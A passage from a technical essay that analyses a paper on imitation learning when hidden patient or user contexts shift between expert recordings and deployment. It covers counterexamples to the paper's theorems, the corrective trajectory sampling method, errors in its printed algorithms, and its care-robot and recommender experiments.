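where $v^*(x)$ is the best value attainable in context $x$. In the counterexample this is $0.9\gamma - 0.5\gamma = 0.4\gamma$. The loss is zero if there is no shift, and also if the shift leaves the optimal value unchanged. That happens, for instance, when the task is equally hard in every context.

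The maze roughly fits this last case. An expert can presumably reach the goal in nearly every layout, though the detours vary in length, so changing the mix of layouts has little effect on the optimal value. A sharper test would include layouts where walls block off the goal, and make them more common in the expert data than in deployment.

Dressing is less favourable. Suppose that even the best controller gets the sleeve to the shoulder of only 60% of patients with a tremor, compared with 95% of the others. If 70% of the expert's patients have a tremor, the expert succeeds with 70.5% of patients. If only 20% of the robot's patients do, a good robot could succeed with 88%. A robot that matches the data would stop at 70.5%, because the recorded success rate reflects the expert's larger share of difficult patients. This loss of 17.5 points is much milder than the failures under Theorem 2. The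 loss cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two context distributions times the gap in success rate between the easiest and the hardest context, which here is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175.

If the expert had the easier patients, $v^*_{\rho_e}$ is larger than $v^*_{\rho_o}$ and the formula gives a negative loss. No policy matches, since a match would need a higher value than the optimum. The ambiguity set is therefore empty, and Theorem 3 is true but applies to no policy.

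Training never produces an exact match anyway. For rewards between 0 and 1, an imperfect match adds at most its own mismatch to the loss:

$$v^*_{\rho_o} - v_{\rho_o}(\pi) \;\leq\; v^*_{\rho_o} - v^*_{\rho_e} + \mathrm{TV}\left(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o},\, d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_e}\right),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If we swap the two distributions in the counterexample, the data show G in 90% of episodes while at most 50% are possible. The closest policy then goes to G whenever it can, which is optimal, and the bound correctly gives a loss of zero.

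The optimisation may still work poorly if its target is unreachable. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation from recordings that lack the expert's actions, points out that an imitator may be unable to reproduce the expert's transitions if its environment responds differently from the expert's. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) explains that a powerful classifier can then tell the agent's transitions from the expert's with perfect accuracy, so its output doesn't indicate which of the agent's attempts were better. The paper's remedy is an intermediate policy, called an advisor, that stands in for the expert and aims for reachable states close to the ones the expert reached.

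In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2022, Tennenholtz and colleagues still claim possibility results for imitation under arbitrary shifts. The proof examined here is from the 2021 preprint, but the counterexample applies to any version where the theorem has the same form.

### Aiming higher than the expert's record

An agent in the counterexample could do better by reasoning about the reward. The expert sometimes went to G, although $b$ would have led to L in every context. An optimal expert does that only if going to G gives at least as much reward as going to L. The agent should therefore choose $a$ wherever it leads to G, regardless of how often the expert reached G.

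Some standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, also match occupancy, although the approach seems the natural way to automate this argument. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies an expert and a learner in environments with different transitions. In a worked example, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method, matches the expert's occupancy and leaves a performance gap.

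The proposed remedy adds an opponent that controls a fraction of the behaviour and, in this example, steers towards the state the expert visited less. Only the combined behaviour of learner and opponent has to match the data, so the learner's own policy can perform better than the behaviour in the data. In the counterexample above, an opponent that took over four episodes in nine and always chose $b$ would account exactly for the missing trips to G. The learner could then follow the expert's policy in the other five. However, someone has to choose the opponent's share. In the worked example, the gap vanishes when that share reflects how much the two environments differ.

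A simpler correction works if the expert's mix of contexts is known. A hospital that can't link diagnoses to individual recordings may still know that 70% of the recorded patients had a tremor. The robot observes the context of every practice episode. If 20% of those episodes have a tremor, a program can weight each of them by 3.5 (0.7/0.2) and every other episode by 0.375 (0.3/0.8). The weighted practice data then have the expert's mix, so both occupancies that the program compares are under $\rho_e$.

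This removes the shift from the comparison. A matching policy is optimal for the expert's patients, and support coverage then makes it optimal for the patients it is used on, which is the result Theorem 3 was meant to establish. In the counterexample, the only deterministic policy that matches under $\rho_e$ is the expert's. The method requires that every context behind the data also occurs in practice. If the reward depends on the context, the ambiguity that exists without a shift remains.

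### Rewards that depend on the context a little

Few rewards ignore the context completely. Patients may agree that the sleeve should reach the shoulder but disagree about how fast the robot should pull. Theorem 6 of Tennenholtz and colleagues deals with this by comparing the true reward with a reward $r_0(s,a)$ that is the same for everyone. If the two never differ by more than $\epsilon(x)$ in context $x$, the theorem states that any policy in the ambiguity set satisfies

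$$v(\pi_0) \geq v(\pi_E) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_o}[\epsilon(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_e}[\epsilon(x)].$$

The proof replaces the true reward in use with $r_0$, applies the matching argument, then replaces $r_0$ with the true reward behind the data. Each replacement adds an error of at most the average $\epsilon$ in the setting where it is made.

Suppose comfort contributes between 0 and 0.1 to the robot's reward, depending on the patient, and the rest of the reward is the same for every patient. If $r_0$ always includes 0.05 for comfort, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the theorem limits the loss to 0.1.

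The same error affects this result. The proof evaluates the expert with the contexts behind the data, so $v(\pi_E)$ has to mean $v^*_{\rho_e}$. The loss in use can be as large as

$$v^*_{\rho_o} - v^*_{\rho_e} + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_o}[\epsilon(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_e}[\epsilon(x)].$$

If neither the transitions nor the starting states depend on the context, the difference between the two optimal values is at most the sum of the two $\epsilon$ terms, so the limit in the comfort example doubles to 0.2.

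The theorem gives no useful guarantee when preferences are strongly opposed. Any reward between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a constant reward of 0.5, and $\epsilon = 0.5$ permits a loss of 1, the maximum possible. The original three-state example is such a case.

### Putting a limit on the shift

Someone who knows only that the population has changed moderately can still use that knowledge. Statisticians often ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion, which they call sensitivity analysis. Tennenholtz and colleagues adapt the idea by limiting how much the odds of each context can change:

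$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\leq\; \frac{\rho_o(x)\,/\,(1-\rho_o(x))}{\rho_e(x)\,/\,(1-\rho_e(x))} \;\leq\; \Gamma.$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means no shift. If a context accounts for 50% of the data and 60% of cases in deployment, its odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so $\Gamma = 1.5$.

The paper also widens the ambiguity set to include every deterministic policy whose occupancy in use is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the recorded occupancy at each state-action pair. Theorem 5 shows that a tolerance of $\Gamma - 1$ is enough to keep the expert's policy in the set. The suggested procedure adds random noise of up to that size to the recorded occupancy, searches for matching policies for a limited number of rounds, and picks a robust policy from the results.

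The tolerance is much wider than necessary. In the 50% and 60% example it is 0.5, but with only two contexts, the change in the mix can't move the expert's occupancy of any pair by more than 0.1. When $\Gamma$ is 2 or more, the tolerance is at least 1. Since occupancies lie between 0 and 1, the set then contains every deterministic policy.

A tighter tolerance is easy to derive. The occupancy within each context is between 0 and 1, so changing the mix can't change the average by more than the total variation distance between $\rho_o$ and $\rho_e$. Under support coverage, the limit on the odds keeps this distance below $(\Gamma-1)/(\Gamma+1)$, or below $(\sqrt{\Gamma}-1)/(\sqrt{\Gamma}+1)$ if there are only two contexts. (The proof of Theorem 5 needs support coverage as well, although its stated assumption is the reverse, that every context behind the data also occurs in use.)

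| $\Gamma$ | Tolerance in Theorem 5 | Sufficient for any number of contexts | Sufficient for two contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The difference can determine whether a catastrophic policy remains a candidate. In the original three-state example, with a 70% share for $x_1$ in use and B in 70% of the recordings, a tolerance of 0.5 admits the expert's policy, "always B", and the mirror policy, which reaches B in 30% of episodes. A tolerance of 0.1 admits only the expert's policy, which is correct for $\Gamma = 1.5$, because the mirror policy could have produced the recordings only if $x_1$ had a 30% share when they were made, and that requires a $\Gamma$ of about 5.4.

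A credible limit on the shift can rule out the bad explanation that Theorem 2 leaves open. It can't help in the version with even odds, which is ambiguous even without a shift.

The shifts in the assistive-care experiments were far outside the useful range of Theorem 5. In the robot's own population, 10% of patients have no impairment, 40% have limited movement, 30% have weakness and 20% have a tremor. In one shifted population, 70% have a tremor and each of the other three groups makes up 10%. The tremor shares alone require $\Gamma = 9.3$, which gives a tolerance of 8.3. The total variation distance between the two mixes of impairments is 0.5.

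### Recovering the missing context from the recordings

If the context changes the transitions, the data contains evidence of it. Once the robot has learned through practice how trembling and steady arms respond to a pull, it can work out which kind of arm best explains each recording.

Suppose that the sleeve slips on 10% of pulls with a steady arm and 40% with a trembling one, and that slips are independent. A recording with 8 slips in 20 pulls is then about 500 times more likely with a trembling arm. The probability that this patient has a tremor is 99.2% if 20% of patients have one and 99.9% if 70% do, so the unknown proportion of patients with a tremor has little effect on this estimate.

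With 1 slip in 2 pulls, the same probabilities are 40% and 86%. The answer now depends mostly on the mix behind the data, which is unknown. Hallak and colleagues raise a related concern about grouping trajectories by their observed transitions. Estimates from short trajectories are so noisy that including them may do more harm than good, so some selection is necessary.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a condition under which contexts that are recognisable in use are also recognisable in the expert data. Their derivation assumes that each trajectory is equally frequent in use and in the expert data, which is generally false under a shift. Bayes' rule gives a safer version, in which a shift can divide the odds of the inferred context by at most $\Gamma$ with two contexts and $\Gamma^2$ with more. Odds of 126 to 1, as in the first recording, would still be at least 13 to 1 with two contexts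 and a $\Gamma$ of 9.3.

The expert's choices also affect how likely a trajectory is, and the agent doesn't know the expert's policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore require contexts to be recognisable under every policy in the widened ambiguity set, a condition one can check by practising.

*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) formalises an even stricter condition, which requires nearly every trajectory, under any policy, to be far less likely in each wrong context than in the true one. With four contexts and a target failure probability of 0.1, the trajectory must be at least 2.5 million times less likely. Long episodes can meet this condition because each step multiplies the likelihood ratio, but a handful of pulls can't.

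The recordings must also cover the situations in which contexts differ. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) requires that, for each pair of contexts, the trajectories in both visit often enough some state-action pair whose transitions clearly differ between the two. The G and L counterexample violates this requirement because context 3 differs from the others only in what $a$ does, and the expert never chose $a$ in that context.

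Reconstruction also fails in the setting of Theorem 2, because the context does not affect the transitions. One can still sort the recordings by what the expert did, such as trips to B and trips to C, but cannot tell which group belongs to $x_1$. Clustering methods generally have this limitation. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), for example, proves under its own model of unlabelled trajectories that the trajectory distribution determines the model's parameters only up to equivalent labellings. The dressing robot can label its groups because it has observed how labelled arms respond in practice.

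When the file's missing context column can be reconstructed, the agent can learn what the expert did for each kind of patient. The only remaining problem is ordinary covariate shift.

### What to ask before using the data

The first question about the reward is whether two patients in different contexts, with the same recorded states and actions, would have equally good outcomes. If they would, the corrected Theorem 3 is relevant, and the next question is how well the best possible agent could do in each context. Clinicians who can't describe the right policy may still know, for example, that a trembling arm is much harder to dress.

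What the expert data records can determine whether the reward depends on hidden context. Whether a user likes an article, for example, depends on the user's hidden tastes. But if the data records the click as part of the next state, and the reward counts only clicks, then the reward no longer depends on hidden context. An agent that matches this data must get as many clicks as the expert did, which the recommender in the earlier experiment did not have to do.

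To test whether the context changes the transitions in situations the expert visited, engineers can run the same policy in several known contexts and check whether a classifier can recover the context from the trajectories. The classifier should be given episodes as short as those in the expert data. It should also work for quite different policies, because otherwise it may have learned to recognise the policy's choices instead of the environment's responses.

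Estimating the size of the shift usually requires data from outside the recordings, such as admission statistics, subscriber surveys or the dates on which a service entered new markets. An aggregate count of contexts is enough to reweight the practice episodes. Without such a count, a defensible range for each context's share gives a value of $\Gamma$, and one can check whether any harmful policy fits the data within the corresponding tolerance. If a harmful policy does fit, and neither the reward nor the transitions resolve the ambiguity, more demonstrations of the same kind won't exclude it.

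## Using a reward with corrective trajectory sampling

Suppose the agent sees the context when it acts and also receives a reward, like a recommender that has full user profiles and counts clicks. This agent could learn without an expert, because reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error from rewards, will eventually discover the best action for each kind of user. Expert recordings are worth adding only if they shorten that search, and they must not steer the agent away from the best policy when the mix of users has changed.

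### How a plain imitation penalty misleads

An obvious way to use both sources is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for differing from the expert. Tennenholtz and colleagues start from this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; v(\pi) - \lambda\, D_f\left(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_e}\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance to the expert counts. Without a context shift, the penalty is safe because the expert's policy, which is optimal by assumption, earns the highest possible reward and incurs no penalty.

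In a one-step example of a shift, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 in context 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 1 in context 2, and every other combination gives 0. Context 1 occurs in 90% of the expert's episodes but only 20% of episodes in deployment. The expert always takes the rewarded action, so 90% of the recordings show $a$. The best policy in deployment takes $a$ in 20% of episodes and gets a reward of 1.

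Suppose the agent takes $a$ in a share $p$ of all episodes, with $p$ at least 0.2. It does best by taking $a$ throughout context 1 and making its mistakes in context 2, which earns $1.2 - p$. The chi-squared penalty is

$$\frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.9} + \frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.1} = \frac{(p-0.9)^2}{0.09}.$$

Setting the derivative of $1.2 - p - \lambda (p-0.9)^2/0.09$ to zero gives $p = 0.9 - 0.045/\lambda$. If this value is below 0.2, the agent stays at 0.2.

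| Weight $\lambda$ | Share of episodes with $a$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.6% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 85.5% | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.75 |
| 0.064 or less | 20% | 1 |

At a weight of 1, the agent gets about a third of the reward it would get by ignoring the recordings. It observes that it is in context 2 and has learned that $b$ is rewarded there, but it still takes $a$ in 82% of those episodes because the penalty outweighs the reward.

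A small enough weight does no harm, but the threshold depends on the divergence and on the size of the shift, which is unknown. With total variation, the penalty is $\lambda\,|p-0.9|$, so any weight below 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while any weight above 1 makes the agent copy the recorded frequencies exactly and earn 0.3. Lowering $\lambda$ to zero during training eventually removes the bias, but the agent may first spend a long time learning the wrong behavior.

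### Choosing the mix of contexts as well

The remedy of Tennenholtz and colleagues is to compare the agent with the expert under whichever mix of contexts makes the two most alike:

$$\max_{\pi}\left[\, v(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho_s} D_f\left(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_s}\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho_s$ is a hypothetical mix that need not equal $\rho_e$ or $\rho_o$. In the example, the optimal policy takes $a$ in 20% of episodes. An expert who faced context 1 in 20% of episodes would do the same, so the penalty is zero.

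Under support coverage, every exact solution of this problem is an optimal policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expression in square brackets. The penalty is never negative, so $J(\pi) \leq v(\pi) \leq v^*$ for every policy. For the expert's policy we can choose $\rho_s = \rho_o$, which makes the penalty zero, so $J(\pi_E) = v^*$. The maximum of $J$ is therefore $v^*$, and a policy can reach it only if its reward is also $v^*$.

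This argument works for any positive $\lambda$. It also covers approximate solutions, since a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum of $J$ loses at most $\varepsilon$ in reward. If the expert was not optimal, then by the same steps an exact solution earns at least as much as the expert would have earned in the contexts met in use, which is a stronger result than any available without a reward.

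Without support coverage, the penalty can rule out the best policy. Suppose 5% of episodes at deployment have a third context, where only action $c$ earns a reward, and no recording contains $c$. The chi-squared and KL penalties are infinite for any policy that ever takes $c$, so the agent will give up the reward in that context however small $\lambda$ is.

Anyone who implements the method from the paper should watch the signs. With the equivalent form of the divergence, which uses a score $g$ for each state-action pair, the problem is

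$$\max_{\pi,\,\rho_s}\;\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\rho_o}\left[r - \lambda g\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_E}_{\rho_s}}\left[f^*(g)\right].$$

The printed version reverses the signs of both terms in $g$ and minimises jointly over $\rho_s$ and $g$. Taken literally, its minimum is minus infinity. The paper's algorithms subtract $\lambda g$ from the reward and search for the mix with the smallest divergence, which agrees with the form above.

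### Replacing contexts with weights on recordings

The corrected penalty still includes the expert's occupancy under a new mix of contexts, which nobody can compute directly because the context of each recording is unknown. In Proposition 2, Tennenholtz and colleagues get around this by weighting the recordings.

Each recording $i$ has its own discounted count of visits:

$$m_i(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s^i_t, a^i_t) = (s,a)\}.$$

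The plain average of these counts estimates the expert's occupancy under $\rho_e$. The proposition states that, for the mix $\rho_s$ in the corrected problem, some weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to 1 make the weighted average $\sum_i w_i m_i$ approach the expert's occupancy under $\rho_s$ as the number of recordings grows. Strictly, $\rho_s$ must contain only contexts in which the expert data were recorded, so the search should be limited to mixes that meet this condition. Support coverage ensures that $\rho_o$ is one of them.

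The proof only shows that such weights exist, but one can write down a set that works. If $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th recorded trajectory,

$$w_i \;\propto\; \sum_x P(x \mid \tau_i)\,\frac{\rho_s(x)}{\rho_e(x)},$$

where $P(x \mid \tau_i)$ is the probability that the recording came from context $x$, given the expert's mix. A recording from a context that is four times as common under $\rho_s$ gets four times the weight. The agent cannot evaluate this formula, but it does not have to. It can search over the weights themselves until the weighted recordings look as much as possible like its own behaviour. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this procedure corrective trajectory sampling (CTS).

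With 90 recordings of $a$ and 10 of $b$, weighting each recording of $a$ by 0.2/90 and each recording of $b$ by 0.8/10 gives $a$ the 20% share that the optimal policy needs. Each recording of $b$ then counts 36 times as much as a recording of $a$, and such uneven weights make estimates noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, the 100 weighted recordings are equivalent to only about 15 equally weighted ones.

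The weights apply to whole trajectories because the context stays the same throughout an episode. In the earlier task with two choices, the expert goes left twice in one context and right twice in the other, so left is equally frequent at both choices in the weighted recordings, whatever weights we choose. If we weighted single steps instead, the weighted data could show an expert who always goes left first and right second, which the expert did in neither context.

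### Algorithm 1 and its guarantee

Tennenholtz and colleagues first give an algorithm that assumes known occupancies. It starts with any policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the mix $\rho_s$ for which the expert's occupancy has the smallest KL divergence from the agent's.
2. Update a cost $g(s,a)$ that is high where the agent goes more often than this reweighted expert.
3. Run reinforcement learning with the reward $r(s,a,x) - \lambda g(s,a)$ to get the next policy.

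The cost in step 2 should be the gradient of the divergence, which gives the change in the penalty when the agent visits a pair slightly more often. For $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$ the gradient in $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial p(s,a)} = \log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} + 1.$$

The 1 doesn't affect the choice of policy because it is the same for every pair and occupancies always add up to 1. The rest is positive where the agent goes too often and negative where it goes too rarely, so it acts as a bonus for going there.

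The printed algorithm uses a different cost, the average of $1/q$ over the agent's visits. Taken literally, this is a single number, so it cannot steer the agent towards one pair and away from another. If the cost is instead computed separately for each pair, it is $p/q$, which is half the gradient of the chi-squared divergence, $\sum p^2/q - 1$, rather than the gradient of the KL divergence. Using $p/q$ is therefore a sensible way to reduce the chi-squared divergence, but an engineer who wants to reduce the KL divergence should use the logarithm.

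The cost update follows the leader, meaning that it picks the cost that would have worked best against all earlier policies combined. This requires evaluating the gradient at the average of the earlier occupancies. The update as printed instead adds the new cost to the old one and divides the sum by the round number $k$. An average of the costs would first multiply the old cost by $k-1$. Without that factor, the cost shrinks towards zero over the rounds and the penalty fades out.

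Algorithm 1 reaches an $\varepsilon$-optimal solution of the corrected problem in $O(1/\varepsilon^4)$ samples if the reinforcement learning in round $k$ is accurate to within $1/\sqrt{k}$ (Theorem 4). The proof uses an existing result for convex objectives. The corrected penalty is convex because an $f$-divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, and minimising over the mix preserves convexity.

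A rough count explains the fourth power. Over $K$ rounds the errors $1/\sqrt{k}$ average about $2/\sqrt{K}$, so reaching an average error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If reinforcement learning needs about $1/\delta^2$ samples for an accuracy of $\delta$, round $k$, where $\delta = 1/\sqrt{k}$, needs about $k$ samples. The total over $K$ rounds is about $K^2/2$, which is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

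The theorem assumes that Step 1 has exact occupancies for the agent and for the expert under every mix, which in practice requires a great many recordings. Results of this type also usually need bounded costs, but $\log(p/q)$ becomes infinite when the agent does something that no recording contains. A guarantee from this kind of repeated game normally covers the average of all the policies found, so the safe way to use the result is to draw one of them at random for each episode instead of keeping the last.

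The theorem also doesn't show that the recordings save any time. By the same count, plain reinforcement learning on the true reward would reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 samples, compared with 10,000 for CTS, ignoring constants. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that CTS is slower. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't show it is faster either, and leave the question to future work.

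### Working from samples

Algorithm 2 removes the need to know occupancies. A neural network $g_\theta$ takes the place of the cost table. In each round, a program picks weights for the recordings by CTS, then repeatedly draws a batch of the agent's own state-action pairs and a batch from the weighted recordings. It adjusts the network to reduce

$$L(\theta) = \text{average over expert batch of } f^*(g_\theta) \;-\; \text{average over agent batch of } g_\theta.$$

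Reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda g_\theta$ then produces the next policy.

For the chi-squared divergence, a fully trained network gives the score $g = 2(p/q - 1)$. In the one-step example with unweighted recordings, an agent that follows the optimal policy scores −1.6 for $a$ and 14 for $b$. With $\lambda = 1$, choosing $b$ in context 2 brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 14, so the next round of learning moves away from the right action. After reweighting to a 20% share, both scores are zero.

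Algorithm 4 searches for the weights by drawing $M$ weight vectors uniformly from all those that add up to 1, training a separate copy of the network for each, and keeping the copy with the smallest loss. The last step is another error. The trained loss $L$ equals minus the divergence, so the smallest loss corresponds to the largest divergence, and the printed algorithm would select the weights under which expert and agent look least alike. The implementation notes in the same appendix describe a search for the minimum divergence, so the error may be only in the printed pseudocode.

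A more basic problem is that uniform draws stay close to the original mix of recordings. With 90 recordings of $a$ and 10 of $b$, the total weight on $a$ averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The chance that a single draw puts 0.2 or less on $a$ is below one in $10^{50}$. Even the lowest weight on $a$ among 10,000 draws would typically be about 0.75. With a chi-squared penalty of weight 1, the agent would then earn about 0.54, which is better than 0.345 but far from 1. More recordings make this worse because the draws vary less. With 900 and 100 recordings, the standard deviation falls to 0.01.

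Tennenholtz and colleagues used Nevergrad, a general-purpose gradient-free optimiser, in their experiments, with a budget of 10,000. An optimiser can move step by step towards uneven weights that random draws never reach. Ordinary gradient methods should also work, since the divergence is convex in the weights. For a given network, such a method would shift weight towards the recordings with the highest average $f^*(g)$.

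The implementation differs from the theory in another way that matters for its results. To stabilise training, the program replaces 90% of the expert batch with the agent's own samples. The agent is then compared with a blend of itself and the expert, and the score becomes

$$g = 2\left(\frac{p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,q} - 1\right).$$

In regions no expert visited, $q$ is zero and the score is only 0.22. The score is −2 where experts go and the agent does not, which acts as a large bonus. The demonstrations therefore draw the agent toward what experts did and barely penalize anything else.

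This also makes a context shift less harmful. In the one-step example with unweighted recordings and $\lambda = 1$, the scores at the optimal policy become −0.52 for $a$ and 0.19 for $b$. In context 2 the agent still does better with $b$, so it keeps to the optimal policy without correction.

### What the correction gives up

The corrected penalty is safe because it is lenient. In the one-step example, some mix of contexts matches *any* mix of $a$ and $b$. The table compares the chi-squared penalty of four policies. The last column is for the case where the expert's mix is known.

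| Policy | Reward in use | Plain penalty | Corrected penalty | Penalty if $\rho_e$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ in context 1, $b$ in context 2 | 1 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ in context 1, $a$ in context 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Always $a$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always $b$ | 0.8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The plain penalty favours the two worst of the four policies, but the corrected penalty favours none of them, so the agent has to learn from the reward alone which action belongs to which context. It can learn from the recordings only that actions other than $a$ and $b$ are not worth trying.

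That may still be a lot. If a recommender can show 100 items but experts only ever showed five, trying each candidate once per type of user takes five attempts instead of 100. Recordings of longer tasks also contain more structure. In the task where the expert goes left twice or right twice, if both steps count equally, an agent that always goes left and then right has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the recordings, whatever the weights. Similarly, a dressing robot could learn from recordings that a sleeve has to pass the hand before the elbow, whoever the patient is.

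Seo and colleagues explain why a lenient penalty would be a poor basis for imitation without a reward. They study shifts in the recorded states and compare two ways of reweighting expert data. Worst-case weighting concentrates on the states where the agent imitates badly. If the true distribution is among those considered, the resulting loss is an upper bound on the agent's loss in use, so reducing it helps. Best-case weighting concentrates on the states where the agent already imitates well and gives only a lower bound, so the loss in use can still be large when that bound is small.

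CTS applies a form of best-case weighting to contexts. An agent can have a corrected penalty of zero without behaving like the expert, as the second row of the table shows. This is acceptable in CTS because the objective includes the reward at its full value, which rules out the bad policies. Without a reward, CTS would face the ambiguity described by Theorem 2.

With weights on trajectories, the recordings exclude fewer mistakes than they would with weights on contexts. Suppose the expert uses a fast pull only on steady arms, where the sleeve slips in 10% of episodes. A careless agent also uses it on trembling arms, and its fast pulls slip in 40% of episodes. No mix of contexts can produce recordings in which fast pulls slip that often. But a program that weights single recordings can count the slipped ones four times as much and the others two-thirds as much, and then the careless agent's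 slip rate matches that of the weighted recordings. The optimality argument still holds, because a wider choice of weights can only lower the penalty and the expert's penalty is already zero.

Knowing something about the shift can partly make up for this. If the odds of each context change by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, then $\rho_o(x)/\rho_e(x)$ lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. By the formula for the weights, each recording's weight changes by a factor in the same range. With $\Gamma = 2$, no recording needs to count more than twice or less than half as much as average. Tennenholtz and colleagues don't include such limits in CTS, but adding them would be easy.

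Knowing how often the expert faced each context helps even more. One can then compute the penalty from practice episodes reweighted to the expert's mix of contexts, as in imitation without a reward, and still measure the reward under $\rho_o$. In the example, episodes in context 1 get a weight of 4.5 and those in context 2 a weight of 1/8. As the last column of the table shows, this clearly separates the optimal policy from its mirror image. With a reward, this method no longer needs support coverage, because contexts that the expert never faced get no weight in the comparison and the agent can learn how to act in them from the reward. A hospital that can find out how many of the recorded patients had a tremor should prefer this method to CTS.

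### The assistive-care experiments

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested Algorithm 2 on four simulated care-robot tasks: feeding, giving a drink, dressing and bathing. The recordings again omitted the patient's impairment, body size and preferences. An expert policy learned from a dense reward, which included the distance to the goal at every step. The tested agents received a sparse reward without that term, so they had far less guidance. They trained for 5 million steps with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

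The experimenters controlled the shift with a number $\beta$. According to the appendix, each expert episode drew its patient from a shifted population with probability $\beta$ and from the robot's own population otherwise. The experimenters compared weighted and unweighted recordings at $\beta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.8$. For the shifted population in which 70% of patients have a tremor, the share of patients with a tremor in the expert data is 35% at $\beta = 0.3$ and 60% at $\beta = 0.8$, compared with 20% in the robot's own population.

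A larger shift changed performance considerably in most tasks, especially feeding, drinking and dressing. Agents with expert data did better than the same algorithm without it in all four tasks, whether or not they used CTS. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that the correction "may significantly improve" performance.

The results are training curves averaged over five runs, and the paper gives no numerical final success rates. Five runs are few for reinforcement learning, where results often vary widely between random seeds. I think the experiment is fair evidence that demonstrations with missing context can help an agent that also has a reward, and weaker evidence about how much of the benefit comes from CTS. Unlike in the one-step example, the uncorrected agents did no worse than those without data, possibly because of the blend with the agent's own samples.

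These shifts were also relatively easy for the method to handle. Even at $\beta = 0.8$, a fifth of the expert's patients came from the robot's own population. Every context the robot would meet in use therefore occurred among the expert's patients at least a fifth as often, and no recording needed more than five times the average weight. The problem would be harder if a hospital's records excluded some kinds of patients altogether.

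The balance between reward and imitation differed from the theory as well. Instead of a fixed $\lambda$, the program combined the reward and the imitation bonus with weights that made their average contributions equal:

$$(1-\lambda_{\text{adap}})\, r + \lambda_{\text{adap}}\, g, \qquad \lambda_{\text{adap}} = \frac{r_{\text{mean}}}{r_{\text{mean}} + g_{\text{mean}}}.$$

This avoids tuning $\lambda$ for each task. But when the average reward is close to zero, as it may be early in a task with sparse rewards, the formula gives the demonstrations almost no weight, even though this is when the agent needs them most.

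### The recommender with a reward

The recommender simulation shows the sharpest contrast with imitation alone. Without a reward, the agent that matched its expert under a fully reversed user population learned a catastrophic policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues ran the same environment with a reward under a strong shift, again with five runs, and the recordings, corrected by CTS, improved the agent's learning.

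The reward prevents the catastrophe, since an agent rewarded for clicks soon learns that users dislike what it shows them. Recordings from such different users still helped somewhat, though the experiment does not show which part of them helped. It may have been something that holds for all users, which would be consistent with the leniency of the corrected penalty.

Both sets of experiments lack some comparisons that would help a practitioner. One is a plain penalty that fades out during training, which also eventually removes the bias without a search over weights. Another is a run with the true context weights, which would show how much performance the search loses.

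### Work since 2022

No one seems to have replicated these experiments, and later research has mostly used other methods. One is reward shaping, which adds a hint to the reward at each step. In its standard form the hint is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ estimates how promising a state is. Over a whole episode the discounted hints sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy from a given start, so bad hints can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. The corrected penalty was designed to have this same property, but shaping has it without any estimate of the context mix.

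*Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) combines a sparse reward for a new task with a few demonstrations from a single different task. It estimates the value of states from the demonstrations and uses these estimates to shape the reward. Estimates for states far from any demonstration are unreliable, so the method pushes them towards zero, which keeps exploration close to what the expert did. The experiments use robots that insert parts, in simulation and in the real world.

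*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives the hints from recordings in which a hidden factor affected the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state. The factor changes at every step, so it is not a context as defined here. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies the idea to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. It warns that learning directly from recordings affected by hidden factors can lead to biased policies and poor performance once the agent acts for itself.

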